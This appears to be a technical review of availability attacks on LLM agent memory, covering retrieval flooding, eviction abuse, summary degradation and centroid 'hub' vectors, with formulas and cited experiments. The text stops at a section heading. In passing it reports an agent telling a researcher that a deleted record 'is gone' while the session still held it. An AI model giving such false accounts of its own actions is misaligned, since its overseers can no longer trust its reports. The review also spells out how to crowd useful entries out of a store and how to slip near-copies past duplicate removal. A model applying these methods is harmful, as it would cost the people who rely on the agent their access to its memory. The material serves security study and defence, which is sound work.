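# Availability attacks on the memory of LLM agents: flooding and corrupting what an agent stores

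## How agent memory works and what it means to attack its availability

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text, but retains nothing from one call to the next. Its context window is the most text it can read in one call. An LLM agent is software that calls such a model repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a web browser or a file system, and feeds the results back in. To use on Friday what it learned on Monday, the agent has to save that information as text outside the model and feed it back in later. The saved text is agent memory (the store, for short), and each saved item is an entry.

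In most published attacks on agent memory, the attacker plants an entry so that the agent later takes a particular action or gives a particular answer. An availability attack is instead meant to stop the memory store from being useful. It can keep the right entries from being retrieved, make the agent answer badly or decline to answer, or make each step cost so much that running the agent is no longer worthwhile.

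### From writing to deletion

When a user tells an office assistant that the weekly backup has moved to Thursday, the assistant needs a way to determine whether that is worth saving. Mem0, one of the better-known memory systems, uses a language model to choose between adding an entry, updating one, deleting one and doing nothing. Agents also store entries that nobody asked for. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists automatic summaries of dialogue, observations of the environment and text from other agents as sources of entries, along with explicit user instructions.

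Many systems compress a conversation before saving it, so the entry may read "Backups: Thursday" instead of the user's own words. This can change the meaning. Lin and colleagues describe one experiment in which stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim with more confidence than the user had.

The software then indexes the entry. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get embeddings that are close together. Over the following weeks, the system may merge the entry with others on the same subject or incorporate it into a longer summary.

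Later somebody asks which night the server has to stay on. The agent embeds the question and looks for the entries nearest to it. Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *ER-MIA*, a study of attacks on this step, write it as

$$R(q, M) = \text{Top-}k_{\,m \in M}\ \cos(\phi(q), \phi(m)), \qquad \cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Here *q* is the query, *M* the set of entries, φ the embedding model and *k* the number of entries to retrieve, which the designer fixes in advance. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In top-k retrieval, the agent copies the *k* highest-scoring entries into the context window next to the query.

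Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic, though real embeddings have hundreds or more. Suppose the query's embedding is (1, 0) and *k* is 2.

| Entry | Embedding | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| The backup runs on Thursday | (4, 3) | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Dana has the key to the server room | (3, 4) | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Water the office plants on Monday | (0, 1) | 0 |

The agent reads the entries about the backup and the key but not the one about the plants. Now somebody adds two more entries, both with the embedding (12, 5). Each scores 12/13, about 0.92, so they take both places. The Thursday entry, which scores 0.80, is now unavailable to the agent when it answers, even though it is still in the store, unaltered.

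Entries leave the store through eviction or deletion on request. The system evicts entries, often the oldest or the least used, to stay within a size limit. Lin and colleagues point out that retention rules based on recency or frequency of access can keep hostile entries while discarding legitimate ones, which makes sense, since a planted entry that is retrieved often looks well used. Deletion on request can be incomplete. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which examines agents as if they were operating systems, notes that deleting a note removes the file but leaves copies in transcripts, summaries and embeddings. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a record of researchers' attempts to misuse live agents, describes an agent that removed several names from its memory file under pressure from one of the researchers. The agent gave an assurance that "the record is gone", although the session's text still held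 the entire conversation.

### Three kinds of store

The example above used a searched store, in which only the *k* best matches reach the model. Mem0 and a similar system, A-Mem, work this way. The store can grow a great deal without lengthening individual calls to the model, because *k* stays the same. It fails when other entries outscore the useful one and push it out of the top *k*, even though it is still stored.

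A notes or profile file works differently, because the software loads all of it. *Bad Memory* (2026) lists the plain-text files that coding agents keep for this: CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex, and SOUL.md for OpenClaw. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes OpenClaw-type assistants that read their memory at the start of every conversation. Because the lines aren't ranked, a planted line cannot outscore a true one, but it reaches the model on every task. Such a file can fail by growing, since each added line uses tokens on every call and leaves less room for the task. It can also fail by corruption. *Ring-0 by Default* finds no admission control on new notes and no equivalent of fsck, the Unix file system checker, for a damaged memory file or a half-applied edit.

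*Agents of Chaos* shows that a request from an outsider can be enough to make an agent's memory file keep growing. The outsider asked two agents, separately, to remember all of their conversations, and each agent created a file that grew with every exchange. The outsider then sent emails with attachments of about 10 MB, and after ten of them the mail server stopped working. The agents had not warned their owner. This is weak evidence about memory, because the attachments brought down the mail server and the researchers did not test whether the growing file made either agent worse at its job.

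The context window also serves as a sort of memory for the current session, holding the conversation so far and the results of tool calls. When the window fills, the software has to cut or summarise something. Flooding or other damage here ends with the session unless the agent saves part of the session to a lasting store, as agents often do. *Bad Memory* describes an early design, MemGPT, in which the model itself moves text between the context window and an external store by calling functions.

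### Availability, integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers sort harms to information by whether they affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality concerns who may see the information, and integrity concerns improper alteration, forgery or destruction. The standard definition of availability, from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information."

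A false entry makes it harder to tell an availability attack from an integrity attack. If somebody plants "the backup has moved to Tuesday", the store's integrity has suffered whatever the motive, so one has to classify the attack by its aim. NIST (2025) does this in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For generative AI, an availability breakdown disrupts other people's access to the system's outputs or functions, while an integrity violation makes the system produce output that matches the attacker's objective.

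An attack on the availability of agent memory puts text into the store to make it less useful across the agent's tasks, without aiming for a particular answer or action. An attacker might fill the office assistant's store with false statements on every subject and not care which of them it repeats. If a user asked when the backup runs, "Tuesday", "Wednesday" and "I don't know" would all suit this attacker. By contrast, an attacker who wants the server switched off on Thursday night, so that the backup fails, needs the assistant to believe that the backup runs on Tuesday. That is an integrity attack, and so is the targeted memory poisoning that MINJA carries out through ordinary queries and AgentPoison through hidden triggers. A practical test for an availability attack is whether some other useless reply would have satisfied the attacker just as well.

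The test is hard to apply because log files don't show an attacker's aim. Some research papers are also hard to classify. Piehl and colleagues set out to degrade reasoning in general instead of controlling behaviour, which puts their work under availability. This label fits one of their two settings well, in which the attacker distorts past conversations without knowing what anyone will ask. In the other, the attacker plants a fabricated answer to a known question, which is much closer to an integrity attack.

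*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) classifies planting false statements as an integrity failure, and a defence that hides genuine entries, so that the agent abstains, as an availability failure. But it measures how much of a memory's value survives, across 120 questions, which bears directly on availability even though each planted statement pushes a specific wrong answer. Results from attacks with a chosen output are therefore still useful here if they measure lost usefulness and not only the attacker's success.

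### How the 2026 survey treats availability

Lin and colleagues classify the literature by six phases in the life of a memory entry and by four security objectives: integrity, confidentiality, availability and governance. By governance they mean accountable control over what enters, changes and leaves the store, and they propose five requirements for it, including the ability to roll the store back. They define availability as access to legitimate memory and continuity after disruption or repair. Availability gets uneven attention across the phases.

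| Phase | What happens to an entry | What the survey covers on availability |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Text enters the store | Very little: the six representative attacks all steer the agent |
| Store | The system indexes, compresses, merges and evicts | Retention rules that keep hostile entries and drop legitimate ones |
| Retrieve | The system selects entries for the model | Defences that penalise untrusted sources and so exclude genuine evidence |
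| Execute | Entries shape plans and tool use | Mostly steering; tests of whether permitted use still works |
| Share & Propagate | Entries spread between agents, users and sessions | Mostly contagion and leaks; continued access for those entitled to it |
| Forget & Rollback | People or software remove entries or restore a past state | The fullest coverage: what useful memory survives a repair |

The survey's closing table compares the evidence behind eleven sets of studies and system guarantees, and marks availability as a main objective in five. Those five examine permitted use, useful memory left after selective repair, snapshot restoration, task performance, and how well an agent can still answer after deletions. They treat availability as something a defence may reduce or a recovery may restore, and none begins with an attacker who simply wants to make the store worthless.

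That gap may reflect the field itself, since the survey screened more than 200 papers, kept about 90 and added work up to 19 November 2026. It may also come partly from the search terms, which included poisoning, injection, extraction, forgetting and rollback. The list left out denial of service and flooding, so the search could easily have missed work on document retrieval that uses those terms.

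### Who can write to the store

An availability attack needs a way in, and the studies assume quite different ones. Roughly from the weakest position to the strongest:

- An ordinary user of a shared store. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) assumes a regular user who cannot read or write the store directly but can send as many queries as the rate limit allows.
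- The author of a page, email or document that the agent reads. This person may never talk to the agent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, treats this as the typical pattern: an untrusted channel writes something, and a trusted channel later retrieves it.
- A compromised agent, plugin or tool with permission to write. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) gives such an attacker the entry format, which is public for many frameworks, but no view of what the agent does and no way to read back earlier writes.
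- Somebody with direct access to the database. *SMSR* (2026) lists a misconfigured database, SQL injection (slipping database commands into an input) and a stolen backup with the right to append. Its attacker can insert entries without credentials but cannot change or delete any.

The restriction to inserting matters because an attacker who can also delete entries can simply empty the table. The interesting attacks make a store useless only by adding to it.

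An attacker's access determines how many entries they can place and how much they control the wording. An attacker who plants text on a web page depends on the agent to notice it and save it in recognisable form, whereas one who breaks into the database chooses every character. The number of entries is also a separate constraint. *SMSR* allows its legitimate-user attacker a fixed number per campaign, and *InjecMEM* (2026) works with a single interaction. Such limits hinder an attack that relies on quantity far more than one that needs a single well-placed entry.

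### How researchers measure the damage

The usual measure in this literature is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It works well for attacks that try to steer the agent, but poorly for attacks on availability. Karunanidhi observes that a memory can show low attack success and still be worthless, because planted entries may displace the evidence without persuading the agent of anything. Four other measures are more useful for availability attacks.

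Lost accuracy is how much less accurate the agent's answers are after the attack than before it. Many question-answering tests score each answer by F1, which combines precision *P*, the proportion of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer, and recall *R*, the proportion of the reference answer's words that appear in the answer.

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the reference is "Thursday" and the agent replies "every Thursday night", precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5, even though the reply is correct. The drop in F1 on one system is therefore more informative than the score itself. Karunanidhi instead uses a model to judge whether each answer is right or wrong, and reports the fraction of clean performance that remains under attack. An accuracy of 0.850 before the attack and 0.300 during it gives 35% of utility retained.

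The refusal rate is the share of questions that the agent declines to answer. It needs to be compared with the rate without an attack, because a careful agent should decline when the store lacks the answer. It also misses soft failures, which are fluent replies with no useful information.

Malicious occupancy (MO@10) is the average share of the top ten retrieved results that the attacker planted, so three planted entries among ten give 0.3. Karunanidhi reports a similar measure for fifteen results. The attack placed three false entries per question, and planted text made up 20.0% of what the agent retrieved. Three out of fifteen is 20%, so the agent retrieved all three for every question. Accuracy fell by 55 percentage points even though the other twelve results were not planted, so an attack can do serious harm at low occupancy.

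Finally, the number of tokens used measures cost. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers bill for them. *Agents of Chaos* describes an outsider who got two agents to reply to each other for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. That loop ran through chat messages, not a poisoned store. A raw total is also hard to interpret, so it is more useful to compare it with the number of tokens the same agent uses on the same tasks when its store is clean.

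### Why results from document collections carry over only partly

Much of the evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system answers using documents fetched from a collection. RAG and searchable agent memory both commonly use top-k retrieval over embeddings, so a result that depends only on the ranking formula should hold for both.

Agent memory differs from a RAG collection first in who writes the entries. In a typical RAG experiment, the attacker's document enters the collection unchanged. An agent may paraphrase, shorten or ignore what it reads, so an attack that depends on exact wording can fail at this step. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested one poisoning attack on several agent designs. On average, the planted content got into memory in 98% of trials, but two of the designs did not always preserve it, and for some combinations of memory design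 and model the agent later retrieved it as little as 57% of the time. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) reports a compatible result for steering attacks. Summarising content before storage mainly makes it harder to get an entry in, and does much less to weaken the entry once it is stored.

Retrieval often differs too. *InjecMEM* notes that modern memory systems tend to combine several signals rather than use embedding similarity alone, and that the store keeps changing as the agent works. Even with text designed to be retrieved, its attack got its entry retrieved in at most 35.4% of cases on a system called MemoryOS. A RAG experiment with a fixed collection and pure similarity search has neither obstacle, so it may overstate the same text's effect on an agent.

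Other differences favour the attacker. Adding a document to a company's collection may take special access, while adding an entry to an agent's store may take only a conversation. An agent can also write new entries based on a planted one, which doesn't happen in a static document collection. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a benchmark study of four channels through which text enters memory, found that agents designed to write and retrieve more aggressively are easier to exploit.

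A RAG figure therefore can't be reduced by a standard amount to get an agent figure. *MemSecBench* (2026) addresses this difficulty by testing the agent software, memory system and model together, because the same planted text can have different effects when any one of them changes.

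## Flooding: how extra entries push useful ones out

In the backup example, two planted entries hid the Thursday entry because both were closer to the question. An attacker who can't predict the questions, or can't control the wording that the agent stores, may be able to compensate by adding many more entries. Enough extra entries can take up all the retrieval slots, make a full store evict useful entries, or lengthen a history until its summary leaves out the details.

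### Competition for the retrieved places

Suppose that a useful entry would rank first for some question in a clean store. An attacker adds *n* entries, each of which outranks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The useful entry stays in the top *k* as long as fewer than *k* planted entries outrank it. Adding up the binomial probabilities that exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *k* − 1 of them do so gives

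$$P(\text{survives}) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{n-j}$$

On average, *np* planted entries outrank the useful one, and its chance of being retrieved falls sharply as *np* passes *k*. In the table, *k* = 10 and *p* = 0.05. In the last column, the attacker writes each text ten times, so the entries are no longer assumed to be independent.

| Planted entries | Average number that outrank the useful entry | Survival, independent texts | Survival, ten copies of each text |
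|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 97.2% | 59.9% |
| 200 | 10 | 45.5% | 35.8% |
| 300 | 15 | 6.5% | 21.5% |
| 400 | 20 | 0.4% | 12.9% |

Ten identical copies have the same embedding, so if one outranks the useful entry, they all do, and they fill all ten places. The useful entry keeps its place only if no distinct text outranks it, which has probability (1 − *p*)^(*n*/10). Copying therefore helps an attacker who has 100 entries but hurts one who has 400. If all the entries are copies of a single text, the useful entry has a 95% chance of keeping its place, whether there are 400 copies or 4,000. Paraphrases should fall somewhere between copies and independent texts. A store that deletes duplicates, a defence covered later, would cut the 400 entries in the bottom row to 40, which are unlikely to push the useful entry out at this value of *p*.

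The formula covers one question, and *p* can vary a lot between questions. If all the planted entries are about travel, *p* might be 0.5 for the tenth of questions that concern travel and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.05, but 400 entries push out the useful entries for travel questions and don't affect the other 90% of questions. The formula also assumes that no genuine entry ranks above the useful one. If three do, seven planted entries ranking above it are enough to push it out of the top ten. The planted entries also have to reach the store more or less intact.

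The value 0.05 is only an example. An attacker who can place embeddings close to most questions, as the next section describes, gets a much higher *p* and needs only a few entries.

Retrieving more entries helps somewhat. Raising *k* to 20 increases the useful entry's chance of being retrieved against 400 independent entries from 0.4% to about 47%, but another 200 planted entries reduce it to about 2%. The larger *k* also lengthens every call to the model, with little benefit in normal use. In *MINTEval* (2026), a benchmark of memory under interference, average performance rose sharply as the number of retrieved documents increased from one to five, then largely levelled off.

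### Crowding without an attacker

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in a store that nobody was attacking. Its benchmark, AgingBench, runs an agent through 50 to 200 simulated sessions and asks about facts from earlier ones. In one test, the researchers repeatedly revised facts while a plain top-k store, which they call naive RAG, kept every version. Accuracy fell once there were more versions than a search returned.

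The main runs lasted 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, and included deliberately competing information, such as another person's value for the same attribute. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each system lost between sessions 8 and 50 on facts that were still in its memory.

| Memory system | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6-luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 37 | 37 | 29 |
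| A-Mem | 48 | 36 | 24 |
| Mem0 | 29 | 18 | 27 |
| SimpleMem | 29 | 11 | 4 |
| Notes that the model manages, loaded whole | 17 | 3 | 3 |

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6-luna did not improve naive RAG, because a model cannot use an entry it never receives. With GPT-4o-mini, the naive RAG agent rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave the other person's value instead. The prompt discouraged declining by asking for a bare value, so other agents may fail more visibly. The researchers wrote lookalike entries into the history, so these losses reflect those entries more than the history's growth in general.

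Adding entries that resemble useful ones has a very different effect from simply adding more entries. In *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) used 50 travel-planning scenarios in which the agent should act on an updated fact, and added eight entries of different kinds. The agent retrieved three entries, either by keyword or by embedding. Before the additions, it answered correctly 84% of the time.

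| Eight added entries | Keyword search: right entry retrieved | Keyword search: correct answers | Embedding search: right entry retrieved | Embedding search: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100% | 84% | 92% | 80% |
| Unrelated | 100% | 82% | 82% | 66% |
| Repeated history | 66% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Conflicting values for the same item | 34% | 34% | 54% | 40% |

Fitting the binomial formula to the embedding results, with *k* = 3 and *n* = 8, gives *p* of roughly 0.19 for unrelated entries and 0.33 for repeated history. The fit is loose because the added entries resembled one another and the stores also held other entries, but both values are well above 0.05. The pattern held across four embedding models, and repeated history reduced retrieval of the right entry by 22 to 68 percentage points.

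When the researchers instead added background material, growing the store from 3 to 135 entries, the agent's rate of adopting a valid update fell only from 51.0% to 45.5%, after dipping lower partway through. On four other datasets, they added outdated values for the same item until the store reached 135 entries. This lowered keyword search scores by 72 to 94 points but embedding search scores by only 4 to 12, so neither kind of search is reliably safer.

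Psychologists have found a related effect in people, called the fan effect. The more facts a person associates with a concept, the slower and less accurate their recall of any one of them. *The Interference Gap* (2026) fits closed-form expressions for retrieval accuracy to data from people and RAG systems. It reports that failures are particularly pronounced when many documents compete for the same query.

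Generic filler therefore probably does little harm to a memory store that the agent searches. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) give further reason to doubt that size alone causes harm. They ran three agents on GPT-4o-mini through long sequences of tasks and varied which completed tasks were added to memory. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about health records, AgentDriver predicts a car's path, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies network attacks.

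| Agent | No additions | Store every task | Store only tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 16.9% (100 entries) | 13.0% (2,411) | 38.9% (1,012) |
| AgentDriver | 40.5% (180) | 32.5% (2,125) | 50.9% (1,178) |
| CIC-IoT agent | 60.3% (100) | 60.0% (1,300) | 63.3% (860) |

EHRAgent's store grew tenfold under the strict policy, and its accuracy more than doubled. Storing everything was harmful because the agents copied mistakes from old records and saved the results as new ones. In a comparison run on AgentDriver, the researchers replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, and the gap between that run and the store-everything run widened over time. An attacker could exploit this copying of errors, but the attack would depend on false content rather than the number of entries.

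### A compromised agent that floods a shared store

In *OpenEvoShield*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate flooding, mainly to see whether a detector would notice it. Several agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash-Lite work on a task and share a store, and one of them is compromised. Before any retrieval, that agent writes a misleading text to the store at least 20 times, varying the wording slightly to get past duplicate removal. It then behaves cooperatively. The paper calls this context-window flooding, but the attack works by filling the *k* places in the retrieved results. Because the near-copies rank close together, a text that matches the query well can fill every place for any *k* up to 20.

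The detector, OpenEvoShield, represents each round of messages between the agents as a graph and flags agents that behave abnormally. It keeps adjusting over 100 rounds as both the attacks and the agents' ordinary behaviour change. Flooding was one of four new kinds of attack that appeared only in the last 30 rounds. OpenEvoShield detected 71.5% of the flooding attacks, its best result among the four. It averaged 61.8% across all four, compared with 19.3% for the best competing detector, and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless agents in those rounds.

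The paper attributes the flooding result to a distinctive pattern over time, which makes sense for an agent that writes 20 entries in a burst before doing anything else. An attacker who spread the same entries over several weeks might leave a much weaker pattern. The paper does not test this slower attack or any attacker who knows about the detector.

The damage the flood did is harder to determine. In one case study, five agents were connected through a coordinator and the flood began in round 55. The rate at which the group withstood the attack rose from 72.1% at the start to 87.4% by round 61. But the paper gives 72.1% in one place as the rate without any defence and in another as the rate for OpenEvoShield before it had adapted. Round 55 also falls before the rounds in which flooding was supposed to first appear, so the 71.5% may not be for an entirely unfamiliar attack.

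In the last 30 rounds, memory-poisoning attacks as a whole succeeded 63.2% of the time with no defence and 13.0% with OpenEvoShield, but these figures don't separate flooding from other memory attacks. The planted text was also misleading, so without a run that used harmless filler, nobody can tell how many wrong answers came from displaced entries and how many from the agent relying on false ones. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that a crude flood is noticeable than that flooding makes a memory store useless.

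### Eviction from a store of fixed size

A flood can also make the system delete useful entries for good. The attacker's task depends on how the system chooses what to remove.

| Eviction rule | What the system removes | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | The entries that arrived earliest | Write quickly, on any subject |
| Least used | The entries that searches return least often | Get planted entries retrieved in place of useful ones |
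| Importance-based | The entries with the lowest scores for importance or usefulness | Raise the scores of planted entries or lower those of useful ones |

Oldest-first is the easiest to attack. If a store holds *C* entries and receives *u* useful and *a* planted entries a day, each entry lasts

$$L = \frac{C}{u + a} \text{ days}$$

A 1,000-entry store that deletes its oldest entries first and receives 10 useful entries a day keeps each of them for 100 days. If an attacker adds 190 a day, each entry lasts 5 days, and only 50 useful ones are stored at any time. An assistant would still remember yesterday's conversation but not one from a week ago. A single burst of 1,000 entries would remove everything useful at once. In either case, the planted text doesn't have to match a question or mislead the model.

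A rule that deletes the least-used entries removes planted entries that no search returns, so the attacker must first get them retrieved. If they then displace useful entries from search results, the rule can permanently delete the useful ones. Suppose the system retrieves four entries for each of 500 tasks and then deletes every entry retrieved fewer than twice. The 2,000 retrievals can preserve at most 1,000 entries. If planted entries account for half of the retrievals, at most 500 useful entries survive, and removing the planted entries afterwards does not restore the others. An ordinary user of a shared store could raise the planted entries' retrieval counts by asking questions that match them.

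Without an attacker, deleting entries based on use works well. Under the strict storage policy, Xiong and colleagues used it to shrink EHRAgent's store from 1,012 entries to 302, and accuracy barely changed, from 38.9% to 39.0%. The CIC-IoT agent's store shrank from 860 entries to 148, and accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. Most entries were evidently redundant. But this kind of rule treats an entry that is important once a year the same as one that is never useful.

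If an importance-based rule relies on a model to score entries from their text alone, an attacker can try to write text that looks important. Xiong and colleagues instead scored each entry by the results of the tasks that used it. Their rule deletes an entry only after it has been retrieved a minimum number of times, so it never removes filler that no search returns. An attacker could also get false entries retrieved alongside a useful one. The tasks would then fail, which would lower the useful entry's score too.

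A poor judge can do similar harm by accident. This rule raised the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when Xiong and colleagues checked outcomes against the correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model did the judging for both storing and deleting. A tight limit on the number of entries is not necessarily harmful. With EHRAgent capped at 100 entries, deletion based on both use and usefulness still did well compared with a memory that never changed.

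None of these experiments included an attacker, so the case for forced eviction rests on arithmetic and reasoning. Lin and colleagues also report no experiment to support their warning about retaining entries by recency or frequency. They describe defences at the storage stage as comparatively underdeveloped.

Notes files can have a cut-off instead of an eviction rule. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the notes that the agent writes for itself load at the start of every session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 KB. Planted lines would keep later notes from loading if the agent adds new notes at the bottom, or push early notes past the cut-off if it adds them at the top. All of a repository's worktrees (separate working copies of the same code) share these notes, so lines saved during one piece of work would take up room in the others. These effects are also inferred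 from the documented limit.

Without a cut-off, a file can keep growing, as the two agents' files did in *Agents of Chaos*, and the only limit may then be the machine's capacity. *Ring-0 by Default* finds no per-task cap on the working memory that an agent fills with downloaded pages and documents. The operating system could therefore kill the agent mid-action, though the researchers did not trigger this.

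### Detail lost in summaries

Some systems shorten a long history by having a model summarise it, and extra entries can then cause useful facts to be lost in two ways. First, the summary has to cover more material. A 500-word summary of 20 useful events has an average of 25 words for each, but with another 180 planted events and equal shares, each gets only 2.5. Second, the history reaches its limit sooner, so the system may summarise more often. If a fact has a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a 90% chance of surviving 5 rewrites and a 36% chance of surviving 50. The equal shares and constant probability are simplifications, and a good model would do better by skipping obvious filler.

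Repeated rewriting loses facts even without an attack. Zhu and colleagues checked which facts remained in memory at session 50. A memory that the model kept summarising had lost 88% of them with GPT-4o-mini, 56% with GPT-6-luna and 60% with Claude Haiku 5.5. Another design, which repeatedly consolidated its memory, lost 88%, 97% and 88% with the same models in the same order. Naive RAG lost none, because it never rewrites anything. With notes that the model managed itself, the loss ranged from 76% with GPT-4o-mini to 1% with Haiku 5.5. A flood that speeds up rewriting should therefore harm some designs far more than others.

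Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, isolated the effect of rewriting memory by giving the model only helpful material. They had GPT-5.4 write lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without any memory. Its accuracy on the same puzzles stayed at 100% when it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles in one pass, but fell to about 53% by the tenth round when it updated the lessons after each puzzle.

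The fall from 100% overstates the effect somewhat, because the researchers had picked puzzles the model had already solved. In a more informative repeat with ten runs on 33 puzzles, the average success rate was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

A further experiment changed what the model could do at each update, using the same material in the same order.

| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy |
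|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, and sees the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but does not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but its own figures make that doubtful. Stopping the rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons as well gained another 20. Poor lessons seem to do much of their harm by influencing later ones. If so, planted text that gets into an early summary could damage later summaries even after the attacker stops writing. Lin and colleagues also warn that a planted entry turned into a general lesson may be retrieved ahead of other entries and appear more authoritative.

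Lessons also got worse faster when batches mixed different tasks than when they came from a single task, which suggests that unrelated planted text could spoil the lessons drawn from useful text beside it. After repeated exposure to near-duplicate puzzles from one narrow family, the model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. The researchers planted no hostile text in either case, so their results make an attack through summaries plausible but do not measure one.

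Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by fewer than 4 points, so length alone did not cause the decline. The decline also occurred with stronger models. When a coding agent running on GPT-5.5 had full control of its own memory, its accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend keeping the raw records and summarising selectively. Agents that had the choice mostly did this, and they generally outperformed agents that had to summarise at every step. Storing records raw also keeps an attacker's text out of the useful entries. But the researchers note that raw histories grow without bound, so a long-lived agent would eventually have to search them or evict some entries, and a flood can interfere with both.

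## Vectors placed so that most searches return them

A flood of ordinary text has to be large because each planted entry outranks the useful one for only a few questions. An attacker who can choose an entry's embedding can instead place it close to most questions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call their version the Black-Hole Attack in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*. The attacker inserts vectors at the centres of groups of stored embeddings, where hardly any genuine vectors lie, and doesn't need to know what anyone will ask.

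### Hubs that arise by themselves

Even without an attacker, a few vectors in a high-dimensional collection are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. These vectors are called hubs, and the attack exaggerates this effect. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) credits Radovanović and colleagues with showing in 2010 that hubs occur in many kinds of data. Other vectors are never among the nearest neighbours of any other. Even in the least affected of several collections of image embeddings examined in *GICDM* (2026), the top 1% of vectors appeared in lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average vector, and 10% never appeared.

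*HypRAG* (2026) links hubs in text collections, the documents that many searches return, to the centre of the distribution. Documents near the centre are fairly close to everything, so searches return them whatever the query. With one common way of building embeddings, 6,980 searches of 100,000 web passages never returned 97.45% of them. At ten results per search, about 30% would have been missed even if no passage had been returned twice.

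### Why the centre is close to everything

Take two stored vectors *x* and *y*, measured from the centre of the collection, and let *m* be the total variance across all their components. Then

$$\lVert x \rVert^2 \approx m, \qquad \lVert x - y \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert y \rVert^2 - 2\,x \cdot y \approx 2m$$

The last term is small because two independent vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. A typical stored vector is therefore about 1.4 times as far from *x* as the centre is. By the same arithmetic, every genuine vector lies about √*m* from the centre, so the centre itself is empty.

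To come first in a search, the centre has to be closer to the query than the nearest stored vector is. Suppose queries and stored vectors have 1,000 independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1. The squared distance from a query to the centre is about 1,000. The squared distance from a query to a stored vector is about 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 90, so even the nearest of 100,000 stored vectors will rarely come below 1,600. With 10 dimensions, the squared distance is about 10 to the centre and about 20 to a stored vector, with a standard deviation of about 9, so thousands of the 100,000 are closer to the query than the centre is.

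Li and colleagues prove a version of this for *n* vectors drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that may vary more in some directions than in others. Let *m*₁ be the total variance, *m*₂ the sum of the squared variances along the distribution's principal directions, and *L* the largest of those variances. For a chosen failure probability δ, the centre is closer to a given vector than any other stored vector is, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

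$$2\left(m_1 - 2\sqrt{m_2 t_2}\right) > \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\left(m_1 + 2\sqrt{m_2 t_1} + 2Lt_1\right)$$

where *t*₁ = log(2/δ) and *t*₂ = log(2(*n* − 1)/δ). The left side is a floor under the squared distances to all the other vectors, and the right side is a ceiling on the squared distance to the centre. Roughly, the condition requires

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m_1^2}{m_2} \gtrsim \log\frac{n}{\delta}, \qquad \frac{m_1}{L} \gtrsim \log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

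The effective dimension, *d*<sub>eff</sub>, equals the number of components when the vectors vary equally in all directions, and is lower when a few directions account for most of the variance. The second requirement excludes collections in which one direction dominates.

The required dimension depends on *n* only through its logarithm, so it rises modestly even when the database is much larger. With equal variance in every direction and δ = 0.05, the exact condition holds from about 245 dimensions for 100 vectors, 390 for 100,000 and 480 for 10 million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can appear at lower dimensions. In the simulations, it was almost absent at 10 dimensions and strong from 100.

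Most of their tests rank by cosine, and a similar argument works there. Here *c* is the average of the stored vectors after each is scaled to length 1, and *h* is the direction of *c*. A query's average cosine with the stored vectors is ‖*c*‖ times its cosine with *h*. Since ‖*c*‖ is less than 1, *h* scores higher than the average stored vector whenever the query's cosine with *h* is positive. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, *h* led the average by 0.23 to 0.24. For a search to return *h*, this lead must still exceed the spread of the individual cosines, so variation across many directions matters here too.

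### One centre or thousands

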